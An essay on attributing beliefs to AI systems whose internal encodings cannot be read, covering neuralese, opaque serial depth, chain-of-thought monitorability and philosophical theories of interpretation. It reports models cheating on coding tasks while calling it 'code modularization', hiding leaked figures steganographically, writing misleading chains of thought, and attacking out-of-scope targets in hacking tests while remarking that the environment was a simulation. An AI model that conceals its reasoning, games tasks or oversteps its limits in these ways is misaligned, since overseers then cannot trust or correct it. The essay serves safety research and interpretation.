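# Attributing beliefs to AI systems whose internal encodings humans cannot yet read

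## Belief ascription and the kinds of encoding humans cannot read

To ascribe a belief to a system is to claim that it takes a given proposition to be true. People do this with one another, mostly without noticing, as when they say that a driver braked because she thought the light was about to change. They also do it with dogs and, with less conviction, with chess programs. Now that language models write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, their developers ascribe beliefs to them too. If a model breaks into a computer, the right remedy depends on whether it believed the computer was part of a test or knew it was real.

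An engineer can print out every number inside a neural network, far more access than any psychologist has to a brain, and still have no idea what most of the numbers mean. Some of the text that models write while working is also unclear. Philosophers and AI researchers have responded in four broad ways. Some interpret the system's behaviour, as they would interpret speech in a language they don't know. Some look inside the network for states that work as beliefs do. Others try to decipher the numbers or the unclear text. Some prefer to ascribe no beliefs until the evidence improves.

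### Propositional attitudes

Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a state directed at a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Desire and intention are also propositional attitudes. An administrator can believe that the server is down, want it to be down, or intend that it be down, and these are three different attitudes to the same proposition. One way to tell the attitudes apart is to ask what should change when the attitude and the world don't match. If the server is running, the belief that it is down is mistaken and should be given up, but the desire that it be down is not mistaken, and the administrator may act on it by shutting the server down.

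Beliefs and desires explain actions only in combination. Someone who walks out when the fire alarm rings presumably believes that there is a fire and wants not to burn. Someone who stays seated may believe it is a drill, or may not care, and an onlooker cannot tell which from the sitting alone. Two beliefs about the same object can also differ in content. A person who does not know that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus can believe that the morning star is bright tonight and doubt that the evening star is. Similarly, knowing that a model has some internal state about a file it opens does not settle whether it represents the file as a log, a password store or the answer key to a test it is taking.

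### How a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software turns each input token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step incorporates information from earlier tokens' lists into each list, and a small network then reworks each list separately. The list at a given layer and position is an activation. A model with a hidden size of 8,192 has an activation of 8,192 numbers for each token at each layer. The model uses the last activation in the top layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. This single run is called a forward pass. The software then adds the new token to the text and starts the next forward pass.

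Information in this scheme travels up through the layers and forward along the text. The model can use the activations of earlier tokens when it processes later ones, but a conclusion that forms in the top layer cannot reach the bottom layer unless the model writes it out. The text that a model writes as working before it answers is called its chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the notes a person jots down during a hard maths problem. Hard problems need many steps, each depending on the one before, so the model has to write out some of its working where people can see it. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers read this working for signs of an intent to misbehave, while acknowledging that they would miss some misbehaviour.

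A written token has far less capacity than an activation. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, one token can carry at most about 17 bits, while an activation of 8,192 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 131,000 bits. Nearly everything a model computes therefore stays in its activations, and it is tempting to use them in place of written notes.

### Four kinds of opaque encoding

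An opaque encoding is any form in which a system carries information that humans cannot yet read directly. Ordinary activations are the most common example, since every language model has them. Researchers can copy activations exactly and have some partial methods for translating them into sentences, but no general method. The number of layers in the model limits how much reasoning activations can hold, because the model must write a token after the top layer.

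Looped or latent reasoning relaxes that limit by feeding internal states back into the model without turning them into words. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes anything. COCONUT, a design from Meta, feeds the final internal state into the bottom layer in place of a token, so a whole line of reasoning can run without text. Other designs feed back a weighted blend of many tokens, or let the model reason in invented tokens unrelated to human language. People in the field call this kind of reasoning "neuralese". Humans may learn to read it. Google DeepMind researchers have reported that they can often work out what the internal states of one such model encode, but Redwood Research, a safety research group, doubts that such methods can fully replace a readable chain of thought.

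The text that reasoning models write as they work can drift from ordinary usage. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that leads to right answers whether or not a human could follow it, so the text can become garbled or switch languages. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak 2025) lists drift from legible English and the shift to latent reasoning as separate threats. This seems right, because drifted text still consists of words, and a reader can at least see that something is off. Drift can also be slight. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, released with the model on September 3, 2026, compares how two models wrote about cheating on impossible coding tasks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as normal code modularization. A reader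 who takes Astra's English in its usual sense will miss what happened, though OpenAI does not take the wording as evidence of deliberate concealment.

Steganographic text looks ordinary but carries a hidden message or hidden reasoning, so readers have no reason to look for a key. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both covertly leaked confidential first-quarter figures. GPT-5.6 Sol hid them in acrostics, captions and image metadata, while Astra mostly used encoded comments in a web page's code, which were easier to spot. Hiding reasoning is harder than hiding a finished message like these figures, because the ordinary-looking text must also hold the intermediate results that the model needs for its next step. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can do this.

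The boundaries between these kinds of encoding are not sharp. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), the Redwood paper, describes a system in which one network turns activations into long blocks of text, a second turns the text back into activations, and the cycle repeats many times. Every intermediate state is text, but training has shaped that text to preserve the activations. If the blocks are long enough to preserve them almost perfectly, the system is doing latent reasoning even though its intermediate states are made of words.

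### Information, use and belief

Suppose researchers can predict, from a model's activations, whether the sentence it has just read is true. Reporting that the model knows whether the sentence is true would conflate three claims that need different evidence.

A state carries information about something if knowing the state helps a person predict that thing. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The test is easy to pass. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, though the tree does not use that information. Likewise, the thousands of numbers a model computes from a page of text will carry information about many features of the page, including some that do not affect anything the model then writes.

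To show that the system uses the information, someone has to change something and see whether the behaviour changes with it. OpenAI runs tests of this kind. Testers alter the model's surroundings in a controlled way, for instance by planting a hint, and check both whether the answers change and whether a reader of the chain of thought could tell why. In one set of health questions, where the planted material was apparently a patient's opinion, Astra's answers shifted, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the opinion. In another test, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything except the question. Astra filled its chain of thought with sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer, so it must have used information about the official somewhere other than in the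 plain English of its chain of thought.

Having a belief requires more than using information. A thermostat uses information about the temperature, but most people would hesitate to say it has beliefs. A state that amounts to a belief should be available for many tasks, combine with different goals to produce different actions, and change in response to contrary evidence. It should also represent that the proposition is true, rather than something similar, such as "the user thinks so" or "people often write this here". Astra's shift on the health questions would fit a belief that the patient is right, but it would fit equally well with a desire to agree with the patient or a habit of echoing the prompt. Similarly, a goal should do more than push towards one output in one setting. It should lead the system to find new routes to the same outcome when the old route is blocked.

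A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute shows why these distinctions can matter. OpenAI reports that the institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its chain of thought, Astra frequently raised the possibility that the whole environment was a simulation, and sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. The text therefore contained that proposition, but the institute was unsure whether it influenced what Astra did and began further experiments to find out. If Astra attacks only when it correctly takes the targets to be fake, the 60 runs are weak evidence about its conduct in the real world. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models had written that parts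 of a real environment were simulated and had acted outside their permitted limits anyway.

Such a case can be misread by under-reading or over-reading. Under-reading is failing to ascribe a belief, goal or line of reasoning that the system has. Here, that would mean dismissing the remarks about simulation as filler when they were steering the attacks. Over-reading is ascribing one that the system lacks, such as a settled conviction that nothing was real, when the remarks were a stock phrase or an excuse that came after the choice. Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely, and how much harm each does depends on how someone means to use the reading.

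### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives a precise form to the question of how much reasoning a system could do without writing any of it down. Opaque serial depth is, roughly, the length of the longest path of computation that passes through no readable text. This length matters more than the total amount of arithmetic because a network does enormous numbers of operations in parallel, and parallel operations cannot build on one another's results. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems, including certain kinds of planning, cannot be solved in a short series of steps, however many operations run in parallel.

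We can count the steps by redrawing the network as a circuit of simple operations that each take at most two numbers. Adding *n* numbers then takes about log₂ *n* steps, since the circuit adds them in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies and applies a simple threshold function, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, sums four numbers in 2 steps and applies the function again, which takes 4 steps. The output multiplies and sums four numbers, which takes 3 steps and brings the total depth to 9.

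Strictly, a function's depth is the depth of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes it. Without the size limit, a gigantic lookup table could make any function look shallow. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so published figures are upper bounds. For the four models in Google's Gemma 3 family, these bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

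Sheffield and colleagues allow more powerful elementary operations, so their figures should not be set beside DeepMind's. For a standard transformer they give the approximation

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the hidden size, *S* the number of tokens in the text, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the long sums in each layer: those over the hidden size account for the term in *d*, and attention's sum over the text for the term in *S*. The 17 collects what is left under typical proportions: 7 for sums inside attention units 128 numbers wide, 2 because the small network in each layer is usually four times as wide as the hidden size, and 8 for assorted single steps.

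Suppose a model has 60 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, and reads a text of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithm of the hidden size is 13, and that of the text length is 17. Each layer contributes four times the first plus twice the second, or 52 + 34 = 86 steps, so 60 layers contribute 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only 120 steps, and doubling the hidden size adds 240. This count does not cover feeding states back into the model.

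| Variant of the 60-layer model | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 5,160 |
| Chain of thought that training has garbled | 5,160 |
| Twice as many layers | 10,320 |
| All 60 layers run twice per token | 10,320 |
| 30 of the layers run four times, the rest once | 12,900 |
| 1,000 latent steps with no text between them | 5,160,000 |

Looping the whole stack *k* times multiplies the depth by *k*, so a model that loops twice is about as deep as an unlooped model with twice as many layers. That makes modest looping less exotic than it sounds. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on their measure. In the last row, a thousand latent steps put even this mid-sized example at about 300 times that. If a model can store activations in a lasting memory and build on them in later sessions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find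 no bound on its depth in terms of its layers, hidden size and text length.

This depends on what counts as readable, and the two groups use different tests. DeepMind's researchers suggest asking either whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, or what training shaped the text to do. The Redwood definition is based on the text's origin. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-understandable material, if its vocabulary has not grown beyond that material, and if nobody has since modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. This rule is designed so that developers can apply it before training starts. The table's second row shows the drawback. The figure doesn't change when a chain of thought has decayed into gibberish, and it wouldn't change if one were full of steganography.

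The measure applies to activations and to looped or latent reasoning, but not to drifted or steganographic text. It estimates how much unwritten reasoning a model could do, which may be more than it actually does. One current model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores high because of long chains of trivial operations, and Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in their definition. A large depth is not evidence of a secret belief, but a small depth makes it harder to credit a model with long unwritten deliberation, at least while its text means what it appears to mean.

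### GPT-6 Astra and the fall in monitorability

Depth became a public controversy on September 1, 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. An anonymous source had told the outlet that OpenAI's forthcoming model used "recurrent depth", another name for a looped transformer. Fortune (2026) reported that part of the model's architecture used the technique, and that its appeal was saving computing power on each prompt. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and co-author of the Redwood paper, wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

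Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's model from 2023. As Hashim points out, Pachocki did not deny the looping but argued that there was little of it. By the figures above, a factor of two is the gap between the first and third rows of the table, far short of a thousand latent steps, and Astra must still write down much of its working on hard problems. But the comparison with GPT-4 may understate the increase, because OpenAI's more recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4. In that case, Sheffield and colleagues calculate, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They add that looping is easy to scale up, and that even a doubling equals years of growth in ordinary models.

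Two days after the report, OpenAI released Astra and disclosed that its monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect what the model is doing, was lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the company's main test, a second model, the monitor, answers questions about what Astra did. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor at most lengths of text. Those that saw only its actions did better, and those that saw everything generally did worse. Most of the loss came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought and more often leaving them empty or nearly so. When the testers compared chains of equal, longer length, the gap largely closed on several tasks but not on a few others, including the health questions with the patient's opinion.

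Astra also has far more control over what it writes. OpenAI gave models arbitrary rules for their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain keywords. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 obeyed the rules 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra can also do more without written reasoning, and the UK institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

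Whether looping caused any of this is disputed. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the fall to more intelligent models and not to changes in architecture. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" and named three causes, none of them architecture: models now mix their reasoning with supervised conversation and tool use, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them much smarter without any written reasoning. The system card makes a narrower claim than either statement. It expresses confidence that architecture does not explain the change in *controllability*, but leaves open whether architecture explains the growth in what Astra can do without written reasoning.

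Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear and consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. Outsiders can conclude little more, because better training and greater depth would both let a model do more work with fewer words. Separating the two explanations would require comparing looped and unlooped models with otherwise equal training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on November 10, gives some support to both. It reports that stronger pretraining and some architectural changes each improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers call these imperfect proxies for monitorability, and conclude from them that models will become harder to monitor through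 their chains of thought as they scale.

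## Ascribing beliefs from behaviour by radical interpretation

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a speaker means and believes with no prior knowledge of either. The American philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis tried to explain how this is possible. An anthropologist living among speakers of an unknown language can compile a dictionary and form a fair idea of what they believe from what they say and do, without examining their brains. If behaviour is enough evidence there, it may also be enough for a language model whose activations nobody can read.

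### Davidson's procedure

Davidson published his version of radical interpretation in 1973, and Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, reconstructs it from that essay and later ones. The interpreter hears what a speaker utters and sees what is happening at the time. Davidson also allows that she can tell when the speaker holds a sentence to be true before she knows what it means. As Gross explains in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, she wants a truth theory for the speaker's language, a set of rules that states when each of his sentences would be true.

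People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, so the interpreter has to work out both the meaning and the belief from the speaker's assent. Suppose the speaker assents to "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and only then. If he believes that a rabbit is there, the sentence probably has something to do with rabbits. But he might take the animal for a returning ancestor, and then the sentence could be about ancestors.

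Davidson's solution, borrowed from Frank Ramsey's work on decisions, was to fix one unknown and solve for the other. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker mostly believes what she would believe in his place and reasons much as she does. She can then take the sentences he accepts only at some times and match them with whatever seems to cause him to accept them. From there she can work towards sentences with no obvious connection to the surroundings, such as remarks about last year's harvest.

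An interpreter who assumes that a speaker agrees with her will eventually hear him say something that is false under her translation. Suppose she has translated "Gavagai" as "rabbit", and at dusk he says "Gavagai", draws his bow and creeps up on a clump of grass. She could revise her dictionary so that the word covers both rabbits and clumps of grass, but it is better to conclude that he is mistaken, since that also explains the bow. Davidson wrote that "error is what gives belief its point". While the two agree, the interpreter can talk about the world without mentioning his beliefs.

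Davidson defends charity, the assumption that a speaker mostly agrees with the interpreter, by arguing that we can make sense of a disagreement only against a background of agreement. If someone denied that rabbits are animals, that they have ears and that they can run, we would have no reason to think his beliefs were about rabbits. Without that agreement interpretation would fail anyway, so the interpreter loses nothing by assuming it, even if doing so can look like wishful thinking. Whether AI systems agree with us enough for this to work is disputed.

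Davidson went further and treated beliefs as constructs of the interpreter's theory that are still objectively true or false of people. Ellis finds little independent support for this view in Davidson's writings. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner states can reject it and still use radical interpretation to find out what those beliefs are.

The problem also arises between people who seem to share a language. In 1973 Davidson asked what entitles one English speaker to assume that another's words mean the same as her own. He later dropped the claim that all understanding involves radical interpretation, but the question still applies to language models. For example, GPT-6 Astra's output used the phrase "code modularization" for a way of cheating.

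### Lewis's constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out from them what Karl believes and wants, and what his sentences mean. Lewis wanted to know what makes it the case that Karl believes one thing rather than another, and was not offering a practical method for finding out. He answered that a correct interpretation is one that more or less fits the principles by which common sense already understands people, and he listed six of these principles.

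| Constraint | What a correct interpretation should make true |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given his life so far |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He tries to utter sentences only when they are true, and expects the same of others |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules yields the meanings of all his sentences |
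| Manifestation | Unless he has a reason to deceive, what he is disposed to say shows what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires come out the same in his language and in ours |

Lewis preferred a form of charity that gives Karl the beliefs we would have had with his evidence and training, mistakes included. A cruder form would give him our own beliefs wherever the other constraints allow. On Lewis's version, a single method of learning from experience should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. A single set of basic values should similarly account for our desires and his. For a language model, the evidence would be its training text and whatever is in its current input. If the training text ends in spring and a president loses office that autumn, a charitable interpreter should ascribe to the model the belief that the president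 is still in office, because anyone who had read only that text would believe it.

Lewis also thought that Davidson put too much weight on speech and too little on other behaviour. He would first find beliefs and desires that make sense of all Karl's behaviour, treating his speech as just more physical movement, and only then ask what his words mean. The interpreter consults only Karl's behaviour and his history of evidence, although she also has access to his brain. This order suits AI agents because they edit files and send requests as well as talk. If an agent reports that a server is down but keeps sending it data, the report and the requests suggest different beliefs, and Lewis's interpreter would not automatically favour the report.

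In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. It is unclear what a language model's kind would be. It might be other copies of the same network, language models in general, or perhaps the people whose writing the model learned from.

### Separating belief from desire

An action reflects both beliefs and desires, so an interpreter needs a way to separate them. Lewis hoped to do this with decision theory, which represents beliefs as credences and desires as utilities. A credence is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) for how strongly the agent believes a proposition, and a utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by the credences.

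Suppose an agent is indifferent between 40 units of money for certain and a gamble that pays 100 units if a proposition *p* is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that the agent doesn't care about *p* apart from the payout. The scale of utility is arbitrary, so we can set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of 100 units at 1. Indifference then means that

*u*(40) = credence in *p*

and the choice does not reveal what either number is. If utility rises in a straight line with money, *u*(40) is 0.4 and so is the credence. If utility is concave, meaning that each extra unit matters less than the one before, *u*(40) could be 0.6, and the credence would then be 0.6. On one reading the agent thinks *p* is probably false. On the other it thinks *p* is probably true but doesn't like to risk a sure 40.

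Ramsey looked for a proposition *n* that the agent does not care about in itself and regards as exactly as likely as not. The proposition that a coin will land heads often qualifies. An interpreter can identify such a proposition without knowing anything about the agent's utilities. She offers one gamble that gives 100 units if *n* is true and nothing if it is false, and another with the prizes swapped. If the agent is indifferent between the two, its credence *c* in *n* must satisfy *c* = 1 − *c*, so *c* is one half.

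We can now use *n* to measure the agent's utilities. A gamble that pays 100 if *n* is true has an expected utility of 0.5, so the sure amount the agent would swap for it also has a utility of 0.5. That amount is 50 for the agent with straight-line utility. For the concave agent it is about 29, if utility follows a simple power curve that reaches 0.6 at 40 units. A gamble that pays the concave agent 100 if *n* is true and 29 if it is false has an expected utility of 0.75, and the agent would swap it for about 60. Repeating this halving gives increasingly precise estimates of the utility of 40 units, which equals the agent's credence in *p*.

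| Test | Straight-line utility | Concave utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sure amount equal to 100 if *n* is true | 50 | about 29 |
| Utility of 40 units | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Credence in *p* | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Would rather win 100 on | *n* | *p* |

The test in the last row is quicker, but it shows only whether the agent's credence is above or below one half. The prize is the same whichever proposition the agent bets on, so its utility curve doesn't affect the choice, and it picks the proposition it thinks more likely.

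Davidson thought a radical interpreter could not use Ramsey's method. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, the interpreter has to describe the gambles in words the agent understands, but she does not yet know what the agent's words mean. Davidson and Lewis turned instead to Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which the agent ranks propositions by how much it would like each to be true. But without extra assumptions, Jeffrey's rankings fix only the products of credence and utility. A product of 1.2 might be a credence of 0.6 times a utility of 2, or 0.4 times 3. Suppose an agent, Karla, considers two welcome prospects: that it snows in London in December and she has a successful career, or that it snows in Copenhagen and she has one. Even a complete record of her preferences would not determine which prospect she thinks more likely.

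Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find that none of the known repairs works for a radical interpreter. Leonard Savage's theory, for instance, requires preferences about acts that have the same result in every possible state of the world. One such act would have the same result whether humanity lasts another 200,000 years or a meteorite kills everyone. Other repairs rely on facts about the agent's mind that the interpreter could not learn from raw behaviour.

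Researchers who study language models have an easier task than a radical interpreter because they can offer Ramsey's gambles in English, in thousands of wordings, and reset the conversation each time so that one answer doesn't affect the next. But they have to assume that the model takes the words in their usual sense and cares about the prize. A model might also treat the gamble as a textbook exercise and give the textbook answer, which would reveal little about its preferences. Consistent choices across many prizes and wordings would reduce these worries but not remove them.

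### The intentional stance and real patterns

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, required less of a system before ascribing beliefs to it. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, describes Dennett's view that we can predict a system's behaviour in three ways. We take the physical stance when we apply the laws of physics, the design stance when we expect the system to do what it was made for, and the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent. In the intentional stance, we work out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and needs, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we would predict that a thirsty animal that can see a pond will head for it, unless it believes that a predator is waiting there.

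A decent chess player can't calculate what a chess computer's circuits will do, but can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to save its queen. Dennett holds that if this approach, the intentional stance, reliably predicts a wide range of a system's behaviour, and no other feasible approach does as well, then the system really does have beliefs. In his view, those beliefs need not exist as separate items inside it.

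Dennett argues that a successful interpreter has found a real pattern rather than made things up. On his account, a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described in less space than it takes to list them. A log of every voltage in the chess computer would run to billions of entries, while "it is protecting its queen" takes five words and lets us predict the next few moves. The short description loses detail, but it captures something the log obscures, because a computer with quite different circuits could be protecting its queen in the same way.

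Dennett adds that we should ascribe no richer a belief than we need to predict a system's behaviour. We may treat a thermostat as believing that something is too cold, but we shouldn't credit it with beliefs about rooms or boilers, since it would behave identically if someone wired it to a fish tank.

### World models recovered from a policy

Predicting an agent's behaviour does not by itself show that the agent has learned anything about its surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned something about them. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent can see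 which state it is in. It is a policy, a rule that always picks the same action given the same goal and history. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent must also be competent. For every goal up to depth *n*, where *n* is more than 1, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. The policy alone then determines an estimate *P̂* of the probability *P* of each transition, with an error of at most

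|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

Suppose a robot has a lever that opens a hatch three times in ten, and an experimenter who does not know this figure wants to extract it from the robot's choices. She lets the robot choose whether its goal for the next 100 pulls is for the hatch to open at most *r* times or more than *r* times. When *r* is small, a good agent chooses "more than *r*". She raises *r* by one at a time until the robot switches to "at most *r*". A perfect agent switches at 30, the first value at which "at most *r*" is more likely to succeed, and 30 out of 100 gives her the probability. An imperfect agent may switch early or late, which is why the bound depends on *δ*.

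If *P* is 0.3 and *δ* is 0.2, the bound is about 0.07 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and about 0.04 at depth 401. The experimenter needs no access to activations. In a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. The result does not cover agents that care only about the immediate next step, because such an agent can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the probabilities.

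Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. The failure rate *δ* must then be below one half, because otherwise an agent that chose between the two goals by tossing a coin could pass the test. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals suffice, each offering a choice between two sequences.

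Richens and colleagues say that they cannot make claims about what the agent knows, or about whether it uses the model to plan, so their result does not establish that capable agents have beliefs about how their world works. The proof also measures competence against the true probabilities, so it recovers the truth about the environment. An agent with a firm but false belief about the lever would do badly on these goals, and the theorem would not apply to it. The competence condition serves much the same purpose as charity, because it assumes that the agent is mostly right, but competence can be measured.

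Richens and colleagues also describe a version that would recover the agent's own picture of the world, including its mistakes, but it assumes that the agent has such a picture and acts consistently with it. Cifuentes's setting gives even less reason to attribute beliefs. An agent there can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so, and for the goals in the proof, no strategy does better than making one informed choice and then moving at random.

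### Language models as believers

No language model meets the theorem's conditions, because a conversation or a codebase is not a small world that the model can fully observe. The case for ascribing beliefs to models rests on a more informal standard, which Lederman and Mahowald defend in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* and call interpretationism. On this standard, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions that cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is a poor explanation, because only the fall shows when the apple wants this.

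Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and then asks what Lu is like. The model may answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of these answers would involve billions of weights, and nobody could use it to predict the next answer. The hypothesis that the model believes Lu is a historian of France predicts most of the answers. Even if the model claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, ascribing that belief to it helps us predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu constantly contradicted one another, ascribing beliefs about Lu to it would stop being useful, and a model that answered every question that way would have no beliefs.

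Lederman and Mahowald also argue from models' ability to introduce new names. When asked for a story that gives a historical figure a new name, a model can refer to Robespierre as "Marion Starlight", a name it could not have copied from anyone. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone. This is weaker evidence than the Lu case, since a sceptic can reject that theory or deny that the new name refers to anybody.

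Frankish adopts Dennett's approach because it is the one most favourable to language models. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac had married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then correctly inferred that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day. Frankish could not have predicted these replies just from knowing that the software's purpose is to give suitable ones. To predict them, he had to treat the questions as meaningful and the model as having beliefs about them. He concludes that even on this approach, language models have only a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action.

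Dennett's rule of parsimony suggests how a theory that ascribes beliefs freely could ascribe so few here. To predict the answers about Balzac, we may need to suppose only that the model believes certain replies fit the conversation, not that it believes anything about Balzac. But Frankish was writing about chatbots whose only behaviour was producing text. An agent that blames a failed test on a missing library, installs the library and reruns the test has acted on its claim as well as asserted it, which is harder to explain by beliefs about which replies fit.

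In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes mental states too freely. By its standards, a robot vacuum wants to clean the flat, and using such familiar words encourages people to assume that machines have the psychology of living creatures. One response is to use the philosopher David Chalmers's notion of quasi-beliefs, which a system has whenever its behaviour can be interpreted in terms of beliefs, whether or not they are real beliefs. DeVita finds explanations that appeal to quasi-beliefs hollow. But someone who needs to know what an agent will do next can make the same predictions from a quasi-belief that the server is down as from a belief.

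### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take the distinction between belief and acceptance from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A belief stays the same from one context to the next and responds to evidence, while acceptance depends on what is at stake in the situation. For example, a barrister can argue from her client's innocence in court and still decline to lend him money. She accepts that he is innocent for the purposes of the trial, treating the claim as good enough to act on there, but she may not believe it.

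Much like a barrister arguing a client's case, language models often work from claims they need not believe, as when they write fiction, play roles or adopt users' assumptions. A model that accepts a proposition in this way for the length of a conversation will use it to produce text, apply it across subjects and keep it more or less consistent with the rest of what it writes. Friedman and Duede argue that a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones is too coarse to tell whether the state it detects is a belief or an acceptance. An interpreter can tell which it is by moving the system between contexts, changing the evidence in some and the stakes in others.

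This could help with the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenges, where it was unclear whether Astra's remarks about a simulation influenced its attacks. Testers could keep the clues about simulation the same but change the consequences of treating the environment as fake, so that doing so permits an attack in one version and forbids some useful step in another. If Astra treated the environment as fake only when that permitted an attack, acceptance or perhaps excuse-making would be a better interpretation than belief. If it changed course when testers planted good evidence that the targets were real, whether or not that was convenient, that would favour belief.

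To distinguish belief from acceptance, an interpreter needs to measure the agent's credence as well as change the stakes. An agent that is 90 per cent confident that a target is fake has good reason to attack a trivial target but leave a hospital alone, even though its belief is the same in both cases. Ramsey's gambles are meant to measure credence.

Friedman and Duede's argument also counts less against probes than it may seem to. They object that current probing methods are too coarse and that nobody has yet worked out what data would let a probe draw the distinction. Researchers could run a probe in each of the altered contexts and see whether its reading stays the same. Most of the evidence comes from the variety of contexts, which could help people who study activations as much as those who study behaviour.

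### The lookup-table objection

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers have listed all the sensible conversations up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block held that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. If he is right, two systems can behave alike even though only one of them thinks, so having beliefs requires more than behaviour.

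Lederman and Mahowald answer a milder version of this objection. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, might persuade someone in an hour's conversation that it had beliefs. They argue that this person would be wrong, because describing ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than attributing beliefs to it does. Under interpretationism, then, a system can convince people that it has beliefs without having any.

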